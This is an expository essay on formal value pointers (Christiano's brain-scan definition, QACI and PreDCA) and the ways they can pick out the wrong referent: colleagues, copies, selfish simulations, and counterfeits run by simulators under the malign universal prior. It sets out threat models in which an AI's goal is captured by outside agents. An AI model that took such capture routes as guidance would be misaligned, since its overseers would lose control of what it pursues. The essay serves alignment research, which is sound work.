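# How formal value pointers can pick out the wrong person

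## How a formal definition picks out one person

A formal value pointer is a mathematical definition of an AI's goal that refers to a particular human instead of listing valuable things such as health. Its designers write a formula whose value depends on what one person would conclude, answer or want, and build an AI that tries to maximize that value. This is a form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity, which means defining an AI's goal as the result of a process, such as a person's idealized reflection, instead of stating the goal directly. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes the typical case as a reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

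A formula cannot refer to Alice by name the way an English sentence can, so it has to describe her by something else, such as data about her brain, a file she wrote, or her part in the AI's history. The pointer refers to whatever that description actually picks out, which could be anything that fits it well enough.

Suppose Alice is a researcher who works on a laptop that her employer owns and administers. Her colleague Bob sits at the next desk, reads her drafts and sometimes types on her laptop. Alice launches a powerful AI with a goal formula that she wrote to refer to herself. The formula may still pick out Bob, her employer, the whole office, a part of her brain, a copy or simulation of her, the AI itself, or Alice after someone has deceived or threatened her.

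### Why refer to a person at all

Nobody knows how to write out a complete account of what matters in a form a computer could use. In *Indirect decision theory*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks a good utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score) probably has no simple specification, so he defines the score by a person's judgment after idealized reflection. The definition of that judgment can be short even when the judgment is long and complicated.

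An AI can also be wrong about a goal of this kind and learn more about it. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of the chapter on value learning in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares the AI to someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs, and who acts on a best guess while looking for better information. The summary contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect a reward signal. If Alice says "friendly" whenever she approves of something, a reinforcement learner has a motive to make her say the word as often as possible, by trickery if necessary. An AI whose goal is whatever Alice really values, and which treats the word only as evidence, gains nothing by tricking her into saying it, because the word is then worse evidence of what she values.

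In a personal blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), one reader of Bostrom's book doubts that any of this makes the problem easier. The reader calls it "kicking of the can down the road", since philosophers disagree about the method of ethics as much as about its results, and also objects to making one person a "philosopher-sovereign" for everyone else. Both complaints have some merit. A pointer leaves the ethical question to somebody with more time and better tools, who may well decide to consult others. Its designers then have the smaller task of referring to that person correctly.

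### The steps that the schemes share

The known schemes differ a good deal in their mathematics, but each one needs the following parts.

1. Evidence about the person. This may be a recording of Alice's brain, a file that she saved on her laptop, or the fact that she launched the AI.
2. A space of hypotheses about what lies behind the evidence. Designers usually take the set of all computer programs, because mathematicians can define that set exactly and because it contains every explanation that a computer could in principle work through.
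3. A weighting, which gives some hypotheses more credit than others before the evidence comes in.
4. A rule that selects the referent. It may take the hypothesis with the greatest weight, or keep all the surviving hypotheses and give each one influence in proportion to its weight.
5. A rule that reads values or answers out of the referent.

The space of hypotheses always contains far more than the designers had in mind. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay on the weighting that most of these schemes use, gives the example of predicting what a human will type next. A program could simulate the human and their immediate surroundings, or it could simulate the entire Earth or the entire universe and look up what that human types. All of these programs predict the typing, so the evidence alone gives no reason to call only one of them "the human". That choice has to come from the weighting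 and the selection rule.

### The universal prior

The usual weighting is the universal prior, a probability distribution over all programs that gives a program of length L bits a weight of about 2^(−L). It is also called the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who introduced it in the 1960s. Each additional bit halves the weight, which formalizes the old advice to prefer simple explanations. The weights add up to at most one if no complete program in the programming language is the beginning of another.

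Suppose, for example, that the evidence is the twenty-bit string 01010101010101010101. Program A prints "01" forever and is 30 bits long. Program B prints "01" ten times, then prints 1 forever, and is 42 bits long. (The lengths are invented.) Both programs reproduce the evidence exactly, but A is 12 bits shorter, so its weight is 2^12, or 4,096, times greater. If we consider only these two programs, A has about 99.98 per cent of the total weight and B has about 0.02 per cent. A third program that prints only zeros might be shorter than either, but it does not reproduce the evidence, so its weight is zero.

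The programs differ at the twenty-first bit, where A prints 0 and B prints 1. The same problem arises for every formal value pointer. The designers have a record of what Alice did and want to know what she would do in circumstances that never arose. Many programs match the record but differ on everything else, so the choice among them depends on their length.

More evidence helps only against candidates that predict the record worse than an accurate model of Alice does. Suppose the candidates are programs that output probabilities instead of definite bits, and a false candidate is 1,000 bits shorter than the accurate model, which gives it an initial advantage of 2^1000. If the accurate model predicts each recorded bit with certainty while the false one can only guess, each bit halves the false candidate's relative weight. The two are level after 1,000 bits, and after 1,100 the accurate model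 is ahead by a factor of 2^100. Brain recordings contain vastly more than 1,100 bits, so a candidate that predicts Alice badly has no chance. But if the false candidate predicts the record as well as the accurate model does, it keeps its 2^1000 advantage however long the recording is.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Translating from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator, and theorists often ignore this constant because it does not grow with the data. It may matter for a pointer, though, because a translator can run to thousands of bits while the margin between two candidates may be a dozen. The choice of language is therefore part of the definition and could in principle change which person the definition picks out.

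The other is that no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, since no general procedure can determine which programs eventually stop. This matters less than it may seem, because a definition only has to fix an answer, which the AI can then estimate. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's scheme to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and complicated to compute exactly, though the prime number theorem gives it correctly to roughly thirty significant digits. It is unclear whether questions about a person allow estimates anywhere near as good.

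### The brain-scan definition

Christiano published the oldest of the three schemes in April 2012. It defines a person as the simplest program that fits recorded data about their brain or behaviour.

First, somebody records Alice. The record may be high-resolution data about her brain, or pairs of inputs (what reached her eyes and ears) and outputs (what she then said and did). The record becomes a fixed string of bits inside the formula.

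Next, the formula takes all programs that accept inputs and produce outputs of this kind, discards those that do not match the record, and selects the simplest of the rest. Call this program H. It is in effect program A from the example above, with Alice's record in place of the twenty bits. A commenter under the forum post *extrapolating values without outsourcing* described a close variant, in which one points the AI at a long string of bits that a human has produced and asks for the most likely program behind it under the universal prior. The commenter wrote that the result would be functionally similar to an upload, a working digital version of the person.

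Then the formula places H in a hypothetical setting for reflection. In *Superintelligence 21*'s version, H has a large amount of computing power, can create virtual copies of himself, and finally reports his value function. One can picture H at a terminal attached to a computer of unlimited speed and memory, working for as many subjective years as he likes. Nobody has to run this session. H is a program and the computer is a mathematical object, so the session's final output is as definite as the result of a long sum.

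The output may also be a single number instead of a value function. The person in the session then uses the unlimited computer to simulate worlds like ours, finds the AI there, examines what it does, and chooses the number based on that. The AI outside the session tries to make the number high. It can form sensible beliefs about how the session would turn out without running the session, much as Alice's friends can predict, without simulating her brain, that she would not approve of torture.

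If the person starts a calculation that never ends, the session produces no output. A time limit would prevent this, and a limit of a million years would be harmless for ordinary calculations, but the setting is meant to allow calculations of any length. No general test can distinguish a very slow program from one that will never stop.

A further problem is that a definition can be perfectly precise and still give an AI no usable information about the person it defines. Suppose we replace Alice's record in the formula with a cryptographic hash of it, from which nobody can practically recover the original, and have the formula begin with an exhaustive search for the data that produce this hash. If the hash is long enough that only the true record matches it, the new formula defines the same H as before. Yet an AI that studied only the formula could learn nothing about Alice. The AI also lives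 in a world with Alice in it, so it could notice that people already predict one another well and borrow their models, or simply ask. But it is not obvious that an early AI with modest computing power would connect a bare formula to the real Alice, even if the formula contained her full record.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) says that the scheme is not an adequate answer to the AI control problem. He claims, however, that it was the first precise goal he knew of to meet his "not terrible" bar, meaning that it does not obviously lead to terrible consequences when an AI pursues it without caveats or restrictions. Replying later to the forum post *What is paul-boxing?*, he split the proposal into two ideas. The first was to represent the person by the simplest model consistent with their observed behaviour, and the second was to extrapolate their values by seeing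 what they would do in a favourable environment. He thought that later approaches had mostly superseded the first. One later approach, which *Superintelligence 21* also describes, is an "approval-directed" agent called Arthur, who picks the action that a human overseer called Hugh would rate highest after long consideration. Arthur has no goal in the usual sense, but his instructions still have to refer to Hugh.

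*extrapolating values without outsourcing* criticized the scheme for assuming one very powerful function that turns a researcher into a causal model and another that gets the model to solve the problem, without saying how anyone extrapolates values. It argued that people should instead study human decision-making directly, just as a project to build an AI friendly to the worm *C. elegans* would begin by finding out how the worm decides. This is a fair point about research priorities, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong, because the definition is meant to leave the philosophy to H. A more serious problem for the definition is how to separate the human from the rest of the world. A commenter defending the scheme raised this question in passing and expected "clever tricks" to deal with it. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already been less confident,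 noting that a rule favouring simplicity may select a description of the whole universe, or a simulator, instead of the person.

### QACI

Tamsin Leake's scheme, question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), finds a person through a question file and the answer file written after it, without modeling anybody's brain. The formula refers to what would have happened in the interval between the question and the answer if the question had been different.

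Alice prepares for the scheme by going through one real interval. On Monday morning a question file appears on her laptop. She has, say, a day to work on it before saving an answer file. The question file must be what Leake calls a blob, a long, distinctive string of bits that serves as a landmark. Most of it can be random, since its content hardly matters.

The formula then has to locate that blob in the world. It ranges over programs that might generate our entire universe, giving shorter ones more weight, and over possible locations of the blob within each such universe. A location consists of one procedure that reads a string of bits from the state of the world and a matching one that writes a different string in the same place without changing anything else. Reading has to return the question blob, and writing the original blob back has to change nothing. Simpler locations get more weight.

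A reading procedure could contain a copy of the blob and return it whatever the world looked like. The preference for simple locations prevents this when the blob is long and random, because such a procedure must be at least about as long as the blob. Suppose the blob has a million bits, and a procedure that describes how a laptop stores files and where this laptop is takes 5,000. The procedure that locates the blob then outweighs the one that contains a copy by a factor of around 2^995,000. If the blob had only 1,000 bits, the procedure containing the copy would have more weight.

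The question file may exist at more than one time, so the formula uses two more blobs, both recordings of observations, to fix the question's place in time. It locates them the same way it locates the question, and accepts a location for the question only if that location is in the right time order with both recordings.

In the next, counterfactual step, the formula takes the state of the world at that place and time and replaces the original question with another, such as "What should the AI's goal be?" It then runs the universe program forward. In this altered world, Alice opens her laptop, reads the new question, spends her day on it and saves an answer. The formula searches the later states of the world for that answer, which it identifies by a cryptographic signature, a string of bits computed from the answer and a key. A random string passes a 256-bit signature test with probability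 2^(−256), about one in 10^77, so stray data will not be mistaken for Alice's reply.

One day is not long for working out human values, so Alice can use her answer to pose a new question, which the formula feeds into the same interval again. A chain of hypothetical Alices can then work for as long as the problem requires, each starting from the notes of the last. The final answer defines what the AI should maximize.

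The formula doesn't mention Alice. It refers to whatever process turns a question file on that laptop into a signed answer file, and it picks out Alice only because she is the one who reads the question and writes the answer. An advantage over the brain-scan definition is that nobody has to specify where Alice ends and her surroundings begin, because the process includes her surroundings, such as her coffee, notes and colleagues. The weakness is that the process also includes everything else that can influence the answer file, such as Bob typing on the laptop.

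### PreDCA

In Vanessa Kosoy's scheme, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), the AI starts from the fact that it exists and tries to infer which agents are responsible for that. The scheme needs no recording or file.

The scheme needs a way to determine which programs the universe runs. Kosoy's theory does this with a mathematical operation called the bridge transform. In this theory, a hypothesis covers both the physical state of the world and the outputs of programs, and the bridge transform identifies the programs whose outputs affect the physical state. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the universe would have been different had the program's output been different. If Alice's laptop calculates and displays the thousandth digit of pi, a different digit would have changed the screen, so the universe runs that calculation. A stone on the pavement does not run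 it, since nothing about the stone depends on the digit. Alice also counts as a program under this test, one that takes in perceptions and outputs actions.

Most programs that the universe runs are not agents. To tell agents apart Kosoy uses a measure of how well a program G serves a utility function U:

g(G|U) = −log Pr[a random policy does at least as well on U]

A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. The value of g depends on how often a randomly drawn policy, put in G's place, scores as high on U as G does. If this almost never happens, G is doing something difficult, and g is large.

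Suppose Alice passes twenty junctions on her way to work, turning left or right at each, and only one sequence of turns reaches the office. A random policy has a 1 in 2^20 chance of getting there, so Alice scores 20 bits for the utility function "reach the office". A stone that rolls to the bottom of a hill scores 0 bits for "reach the bottom", because it would end up there under any policy.

The measure needs a correction because any behaviour scores highly under a utility function made to fit it. For example, the rule "take exactly these twenty turns" also gives Alice 20 bits. The scheme therefore favours simpler utility functions, giving each U a weight proportional to 2^(−K(U)) multiplied by 2^(g(G|U)), where K(U) is the length of the shortest description of U. If "reach the office" takes 10 bits to describe and a patternless list of twenty turns takes 20, their weights are proportional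 to 2^10 and 2^0, so the sensible interpretation gets 1,024 times as much weight.

Once the AI has identified agents and can measure their agency, it looks for its precursors. A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing, meaning that the universe would not have run the AI's program if the agent had followed a different policy. Alice is a precursor because she could have left the launch button alone. But Bob could have unplugged the laptop, the employer could have cancelled the project, and Alice's parents could have had no children, so they are precursors too. The scheme needs a further rule to choose the user from among them. For instance, it could set a limit on agency that excludes anything much more capable than a human, and prefer the agent nearest to the AI in the causal chain.

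In the last step, PreDCA infers the user's utility function from past actions, using the weighting just described. If the rule has selected Alice, the AI considers everything she did, weights each utility function, and acts to increase her expected utility. Unlike the brain-scan definition and QACI, PreDCA doesn't collect answers from Alice, so it involves no terminal or period of deliberation.

### The wrong person and the misread person

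Any of these schemes can fail in two ways. The formula can refer to the wrong person, such as Bob, and the AI then serves Bob's values accurately. Or it can refer to Alice but get her values wrong. To tell which has happened, we can suppose that the last step, the readout, works perfectly. If the AI would still serve someone other than Alice, the fault lies in the reference.

Suppose Alice has worked until midnight every day this month. She may value work above sleep and plan her days well, or she may value sleep and be bad at stopping. Her behaviour fits both explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that this problem is general, because behaviour depends on both what an agent wants and how it pursues it, and many combinations of the two fit any record of behaviour. Some of these combinations are absurd, such as a perfect planner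 who wants to do whatever Alice does, or a planner who wants the opposite of what Alice wants and always does what it least wants. Preferring simple combinations does not help, because the absurd ones are at least roughly as simple as the true one. The paper concludes that an observer needs normative assumptions, which "cannot be deduced exclusively from observations".

PreDCA's measure of agency amounts to such an assumption. It rules out the upside-down interpretation, because every random policy does at least as well as an agent who always does the worst thing, so that agent scores zero. It is less clear that the measure rules out the flattering interpretation, which is penalized only for the length of its description. Alice's late nights also remain hard to interpret, because the measure tends to treat what a person effectively brings about as what she wants.

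In 2020 the researcher John Wentworth described "the pointers problem", which has a confusingly similar name but concerns the things that people's values are about. Alice wants her friend to be happy, but her friend's happiness is something she never observes directly and only represents in her own picture of the world. An AI with a different picture has to work out what, if anything, in its picture corresponds to that happiness. This problem arises after the AI has found the right Alice, when it could still misread her values. Solving it would not tell the AI which of several candidates is Alice.

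The risk of misreading a person depends on what a scheme tries to extract from the definition of that person. Christiano, in the reply to *What is paul-boxing?*, advised against extracting values from a definition of a mind. He preferred to use the definition for something more robust, such as "do whatever it is that people want", and to have the AI ask people when the time comes, if necessary in a hypothetical simulation. The AI then doesn't have to guess Alice's wishes from her late nights, since she can explain what she wants. He also thought that the delicacy of minds makes it easier to specify a person precisely, because a slightly wrong model soon makes wrong predictions and observers can reject it. This agrees with the arithmetic of the universal prior for candidates that differ from Alice somewhere in the record.

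Asking a person what they value can still lead to misreading, because the circumstances of the question affect the reply. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives hunger as an example. A hungry person is less charitable and thinks less clearly, which suggests leaving hunger out of the model, but the capacity to be hungry is also part of what makes people sympathize with one another. Whoever sets up the reflection has to decide whether to include it, and the decision may alter the values that come out after centuries of subjective time. Still, with the brain-scan definition and QACI, most of the difficulty lies in referring to the right person rather than in interpreting their answer. Both definitions use the referent's considered answer as given, which is sensible if the referent is Alice but gives no protection if the definition has picked out someone else.

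Picking out the wrong person and misreading the right one are hard to tell apart when the right person is in the wrong condition. Suppose somebody threatens Alice on Monday afternoon and she writes her answer under duress. It is more useful to treat Alice on Monday morning and Alice under threat as separate candidates than to say that the formula found Alice and misread her. A formula can distinguish the two by the same means it uses to distinguish Alice from Bob, such as a cutoff, which is a date after which nothing that happens to the person can change what the pointer refers to.

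## Landing on a copy or a simulation of the person

A computer running an exact model of Alice would match all the evidence a formal value pointer could use to find her. The pointer would then have at least two candidates, and no further data about Alice could distinguish them. This is harmless if the copy always does what Alice would do, because the AI gets the same goal from either one, but very harmful if somebody else runs the copy and can alter its answers.

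### When a copy is a wrong referent

Philosophers of personal identity have long argued about cases in which one person becomes two. Derek Parfit imagined surgeons who divide a patient's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up remember the patient's life and have the patient's character. They can't both be identical to the patient, because then they would be identical to each other, and they are two people. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone continues the patient's memories, intentions and character, as both people do here, rather than that someone is identical to the patient. David Lewis wanted to keep the view that identity is what matters. He described a person as a series of momentary stages linked by memory and character, so on his account there were two people all along, who shared their early stages as two roads can share a stretch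 before they fork.

The designers of a pointer don't need to settle this dispute. Suppose a company scans Alice on Sunday night and starts a simulated Alice on Monday morning. If Parfit is right, there is no deep fact about which of the two is the real Alice, so a formula can pick either one without missing anything. If Lewis is right, the name "Alice" was already ambiguous on Sunday. On both views, the designers only need to know whether the two Alices would give the AI different goals.

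Under the brain-scan definition, copying Alice would not change the result, because the program H receives inputs only from the terminal in the imagined session. If the recording ended on Sunday, nothing that happens to either Alice on Monday enters the formula. Running H in a thousand data centres would not create a second H, just as a thousand calculators all compute the same square root function. Two programs with different code that agree on every possible input would also produce the same session, so it doesn't matter which one is used.

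QACI looks for Alice in physical places, so it has to deal with many versions of her. Leake and Persson, who wrote the scheme out in full as formulas, let the universe program produce many possible later states instead of one. For a quantum universe, they expect these states to correspond to the branches of the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. So after the formula replaces the question on Alice's laptop, many slightly different Alices exist, and they save different answers because, for example, one sleeps badly and another has a good idea.

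The formula has to combine these answers. In this version of QACI, each answer is a piece of mathematics that defines a rule for scoring the actions the AI could take. Suppose that Alices with 70 per cent of the total weight define the same scoring rule in a thousand different wordings, while Alices with the other 30 per cent all copy one formula from a textbook. If the QACI formula took the most common text, it would choose the textbook formula, because no other wording has more than about 0.07 per cent of the weight. Leake and Persson avoid this by evaluating each answer as mathematics and adding up the weights of answers that define the same rule, so the first rule gets 70 per cent of the influence. They suggest averaging the rules, or possibly using a bargaining method that makes it harder for a rule to gain influence through threats.

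Averaging seems reasonable when the many Alices differ by chance. Each is as much a continuation of Monday's Alice as any other, and the average reflects what she would tend to say.

### Counting copies

Kosoy denies that there is a definite number of copies to count. In the podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the host Daniel Filan asked her whether an agent should expect to be in a universe that contains ten copies of it rather than one. She answered that the number makes no difference in her theory. Two servers in separate rooms that run the same program look like two copies. Suppose somebody moves them into the same room, then replaces them with a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. It is hard to say when two copies became one. It would also be odd if a computer with thicker wires contained more copies of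 a person.

Kosoy's theory does distinguish copies that observe different things. If the universe runs Alice's program with the input "red room" and also with the input "green room", the theory counts two Alices. For any single history of observations, the universe either runs her program on that history or does not, though a hypothesis may leave this uncertain. Kosoy also counts a program as an uploaded human if it computes the same thing as one. PreDCA therefore gives a simulated Alice no extra weight for having many copies. A rule that gave weight to each copy would favor whoever could make the most copies, which might be the AI.

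Martín Soto, a researcher who wrote a critique of PreDCA in 2022, objected to the test that Kosoy's theory uses to decide which programs the universe runs. He pointed out that it detects every program whose output the universe holds information about, including programs that nobody runs. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a set of axioms, and another searches for a mathematical structure that satisfies them, which would prove that they contain no contradiction. At most one of the searches can succeed. If someone runs the first and finds a contradiction, they also learn that the second would fail, so a different result from the second would imply a different physical world. The test then reports that the universe runs both.

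This could matter a great deal if one of the programs contained a person. Soto imagined a simulated room in which a computer gives somebody an electric shock if it finds a contradiction, and a program that outputs only whether the person screamed. The search for a satisfying structure gives the same information with yes and no reversed. If giving the same information were enough to count as running the program, anyone who ran the search would also be running a simulation of a person in pain.

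Kosoy replied that the simulated room contains many computations besides the scream, because the person in it is constantly producing outputs. The bare search holds no information about those outputs, so the bridge transform does not detect a person there. Soto accepted this answer, which also gives a sensible result in ordinary cases. If Bob correctly predicts that Alice will refuse a bribe, his brain holds one fact about what her program does, which is not enough for it to contain a second Alice. It is harder to say whether a model that gets nine-tenths of her behaviour right would contain one.

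Soto also objected to how the theory handles copies. At the time, it let an AI give positive value to running a computation, but not negative value. An AI with such a goal could not treat the misery of a simulated Alice as something to prevent, even if Alice would consider it terrible. Kosoy had acknowledged the restriction as a problem, and Soto doubted that she could remove it without substantially changing the framework.

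### Copies with selfish values

Two exact copies of a person are not interchangeable if the person wants something for herself. In an online discussion after the brain-scan definition was published in 2012, one commenter asked what would happen if egoism is the correct morality, or if people's real values are largely selfish. The commenter expected the simulated humans inside the definition to eventually realize this and make the AI value them instead of the biological humans outside.

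The difficulty comes from the word "I", which refers to whoever is speaking. Suppose Alice wants a long and comfortable life for herself, and the formula picks out H, a perfect copy of her. When H says "I want a long and comfortable life" at the end of the session, H is sincere and has Alice's values, but "I" refers to H. An AI that adopts H's goal might build an enormous computer to run H in luxury and do nothing for Alice, whose brain the designers recorded.

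The obvious remedy is to ask H to answer on behalf of the Alice outside. That works if H cares about her or about people generally, but a wholly selfish H has no reason to comply. Even a selfish H may have nothing to gain from our world if he values experiences in an imagined session, since his unlimited computer can give him any surroundings he likes. If he decides that only physically real experiences count, however, he has a strong motive to get the AI to make him physically real.

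One defender of the definition admitted in the same discussion that his views about the moral importance of people in hypothetical situations would change if he discovered he was in one. Another participant described the arrangement as a trade. The AI can act in our world but cares only about the number the session produces. The people in the session control that number and care about our world, so the AI improves our world in exchange for a high number. If they stop caring about our world, they will want something else instead.

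QACI still has this problem even though it places its hypothetical Alice in an ordinary office. The real Alice received a file of random bits on Monday morning, so an Alice who understands the scheme and finds a sensible question about the AI's goal in the file can infer that she is in the altered world. PreDCA has no session in which Alice could discover this, but if it concludes that she wants pleasant experiences for the program that is Alice, a simulated Alice in pleasant surroundings would satisfy the goal.

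How much this matters depends on how selfish people are after long reflection. Most people care about their families, and a copy of Alice would remember and love the same children. If people's values are partly selfish and partly unselfish, the outside world would probably lose some resources but not everything. The commenter thought that every form of indirect normativity would have trouble making selfish values refer to the right person, and this seems correct for any scheme that relies on asking a copy what it wants.

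### How a simulator could take control

A counterfeit is a candidate that matches the evidence about the person but whose outputs another agent controls. Christiano described the danger in December 2011, a few months before he published the brain-scan definition. He considered an agent that has far greater resources than the person and is simulating them. The agent can predict what the person will say by simulating the experiment in advance. If it can also change the person's surroundings, it can control the result without the person noticing.

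The argument, applied to Alice, goes as follows.

1. A short program generates a universe with simple laws. After a very long time, intelligent agents develop there and acquire enormous computing power.
2. The agents simulate other universes, including ours, and find Alice and the recording of her brain.
3. They write a string of outputs into some part of their own world. For every input in the recording, they write exactly what Alice did.
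4. For inputs that are not in the recording, such as the opening of the reflection session, they write whatever suits them.

A program that runs this universe and reads off the recorded part of it fits the recording perfectly, so the brain-scan formula cannot reject it. If it is the shortest program that fits, it becomes H, and the AI would then work towards a goal that the simulators chose.

A program that copies a pattern and then departs from it normally needs an instruction to depart, as program B did in the "01" example. A program that generates simulators of Alice can leave out most of that instruction, because the simulators decide when to stop copying her.

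A departure from ordinary physics can sometimes be simple to describe even without any agents. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an AI whose camera goes black because somebody throws a towel over it. If the AI describes the world only through its own observations, "ordinary physics until all the pixels are black, then different physics" is barely longer than "ordinary physics". Stated in terms of physics, this would be a very strange law, because nothing about that camera or towel is special. The reflection session is similar because a blank terminal is easy to describe and unlike anything in Alice's recording.

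Christiano also raised the case of agents that follow timeless decision theory. Such an agent chooses as if it were settling the result of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. Simulators cannot physically reach into our universe, so an agent that considered only the physical effects of its actions would have no reason to try to influence us. But an agent that follows timeless decision theory might reason that people elsewhere are writing formulas that depend on what it does, and act to influence them.

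### The arithmetic of a counterfeit

Suppose that the direct description of Alice takes 1,000 bits and the description that goes through a simulator takes 980. The totals might break down like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the description | Direct | Through a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the universe | 500 bits | 400 bits |
| Where in that universe to read | 300 bits | 80 bits |
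| How to translate what is there into inputs and outputs | 200 bits | 0 bits |
| Selecting Alice among the simulators' many targets | 0 bits | 500 bits |
| Total | 1,000 bits | 980 bits |

The counterfeit is 20 bits shorter, so it has 2^20 (about a million) times as much weight. If the rule picks the simplest program, the simulators get all the influence. If the rule gives every surviving program influence in proportion to its weight, Alice keeps about 0.0001% of it.

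The last component of the simulator's total arises because the simulators may want to influence many formulas in many universes, but a given part of their world can display only one string of outputs. They can choose among their targets at random, favoring the ones they consider important. A program that produces Alice's string has to specify how each random choice came out, and 500 coin flips take 500 bits to specify. The simulators can probably reduce the number of bits by concentrating on formulas with large consequences, and a formula that sets the goal of a powerful AI is an obvious one.

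The result is very sensitive to the figures. If the simulators needed 40 more coin flips to settle on Alice, their description would take 1,020 bits and Alice would be ahead by a million to one. Nobody knows either total nearly that accurately. The argument shows that a small difference between two large unknown numbers decides who controls the AI, and gives some reasons to expect that difference to favour the simulators.

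The result also depends on the selection rule. Suppose the direct description is the shortest, but 1,000 different simulator programs are each 5 bits longer. Each has one thirty-second of the direct description's weight, so together they have about 31 times its weight. A rule that takes only the simplest program picks Alice, but if influence is proportional to weight, she gets about 3 per cent of it, unless other descriptions of the real Alice add to her share.

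### What the simulators would need

Simple universes would have to contain agents, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that this is likely. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few rules about their neighbours. The rules fit into a very short program, yet the patterns they produce can carry out any computation. The essay argues that evolution or something like it would quite likely produce agents in such a world eventually. The universal prior does not penalise a program for the time this takes.

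The agents would also have to care about what happens outside their universe. Some might care about happiness or beauty wherever it occurs. Others might want to trade with agents elsewhere, even though neither side could ever observe whether the other kept the bargain. Agents with only local concerns would have no reason to interfere with our formulas. A few universes with agents who do care would be enough to produce counterfeits of the person, but the fewer such universes there are, the more bits it takes to specify one.

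Another obstacle is that agents inside a program can't see which part of their world the program prints. Critics have argued that the agents' guesses could be no better than chance, in which case they would gain nothing over a program that happened to print the right string. Defenders answer that the agents need to do only slightly better than chance. They can write their outputs in places that are simple to describe, such as the brightest object in the sky or the first artificial structure of a certain size. They could always guess at random, and would presumably choose a better strategy if they found one.

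One could also object that if simulators can find Alice with a short program by looking for formulas that matter, an honest program could do the same and report accurately on the person in them. Its code would have to define what matters, whereas the simulators work that out for themselves. It is not obvious which program is shorter. Defenders of the argument tend to think that evolving agents takes a shorter program than defining importance, but they concede that the answer depends entirely on the constants.

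### Replies to the argument

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, doubts that simulators could carry out the plan. The simulators live inside a computer program, so they can't calculate the universal prior exactly or simulate anybody who does. They might simulate someone who uses a computable approximation, but they influence the exact prior, and it is unclear whether that influence carries over to the approximation.

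The simulators may also run out of time. Suppose their universe contains a computer that simulates a second universe, where somebody runs a large collection of programs, including the simulators' own universe. Each level includes stars and galaxies irrelevant to the plan, so each inner copy runs more slowly than the one that contains it. By the time the simulators saw somebody read their output, the part of their history that produced it would be long past.

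nostalgebraist adds that anyone who used such a procedure in practice would want results quickly, and would therefore favour fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe before it prints anything would rank very low. The simulators' plan needs somebody who trusts short programs however slow they are, and sensible people don't do that.

Participants in the discussion under the post disagreed about whether the simulators need exact knowledge. One participant compared the simulators to an expert hired by a government along with nine others. The expert can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and use this to gain influence, without building a replica of the government. nostalgebraist replied that small approximation errors may have large effects. For example, engineers who ignore the very thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing, which behaves differently from the rest,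 get the forces on the wing badly wrong. An approximation of the prior would similarly contain programs that use cruder approximations, which contain programs that use still cruder ones, and nobody has shown that the series converges. The other side pointed out that chess programs play well even when they treat moves far ahead as random.

Simulators are themselves trying to work out where they are, and nostalgebraist asks why they would spend scarce resources on making such reasoning less reliable for everybody. The plan makes sense only if they can deceive someone who cannot deceive them back.

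The designers of a formal value pointer write the exact universal prior into the AI's goal, with no penalty for slow programs, and the AI has to act on whatever the formula refers to. One objection to the malign-prior argument is that sensible people favour fast programs, but this has little force for the brain-scan definition, whose formula doesn't favour them. One participant in the discussion thought the malign-prior argument applies only to abstract designs whose parts somebody specifies by hand, not to AI systems trained on large amounts of data. The brain-scan definition and QACI are both hand-specified designs.

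Capturing the pointer is also easier for the simulators than manipulating a forecaster would be. To mislead a forecaster, they would have to work out which false predictions lead to the actions they want. To capture the brain-scan definition, they only have to copy Alice for as long as the recording lasts and then report their own utility function. They don't need to know how the AI reasons about them, and they have no particular deadline, because the formula's value does not depend on when anyone calculates it. The objection about time still applies if the simulators tailor their answers to the AI's behaviour instead of giving a fixed one, since they would then have to predict an AI that is trying to predict them.

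### Defences in the weighting and in QACI

One natural defence is to penalise programs for running time as well as length. Suppose the penalty is one bit for each doubling of running time, and the simulators' program takes 2^40 times as long as the direct description. It then loses 40 bits, which turns a 20-bit lead into a 20-bit deficit. But an accurate description of Alice may also be slow, especially if it starts from the beginning of the universe. A time penalty would favour quick, rough imitations of Alice, which might match her recording but go wrong as soon as the session began. In 2011, Christiano similarly thought that changing the measure of simplicity might solve individual problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

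QACI includes a partial defence against later copies. Someone could copy Alice's question file after Monday, put it on a million machines, and have their own staff write the answers. Leake and Persson's formula therefore uses only the matching states of the world that are closest in time to the point from which it searches. The file is long and random, so it is extremely unlikely to exist anywhere before Alice's team generates it, and the formula selects the original over later forgeries.

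This works against a forger who lives in Alice's future, but it may not work against a simulation in another universe. The formula gives weight to every universe program, including those in which the file first appears inside a simulation and the simulated laptop is the closest match. The implementation that Leake and Persson sketch penalizes such simulations somewhat, because a state's weight falls with roughly the square of the number of steps needed to reach it. A simulated Monday that takes a million times as many steps to reach gets about one-trillionth of the weight, a penalty of about 40 bits. Whether this is enough depends on the same unknown totals as before.

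The signature on the answer file does not help much either. Leake and Persson want a signature that Alice's team can compute but that is too hard to compute for the AI, or for the procedures that read files out of the world. They suggest it could require a quantum computer, with the AI limited to ordinary ones. This prevents a reading procedure from inventing an answer and signing it. But simulators with the resources to run a whole universe could change what Alice typed and then let the simulated laptop sign it.

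Leake and Persson wonder whether a different kind of goal would help with simulations that an attacker has hijacked. An AI that cared about outcomes in the world instead of scores for its actions might reason that it can't do much inside a hijacked simulation, and so concentrate on the cases where it is in the real world. They say it is not clear how to arrange this, or whether it would help.

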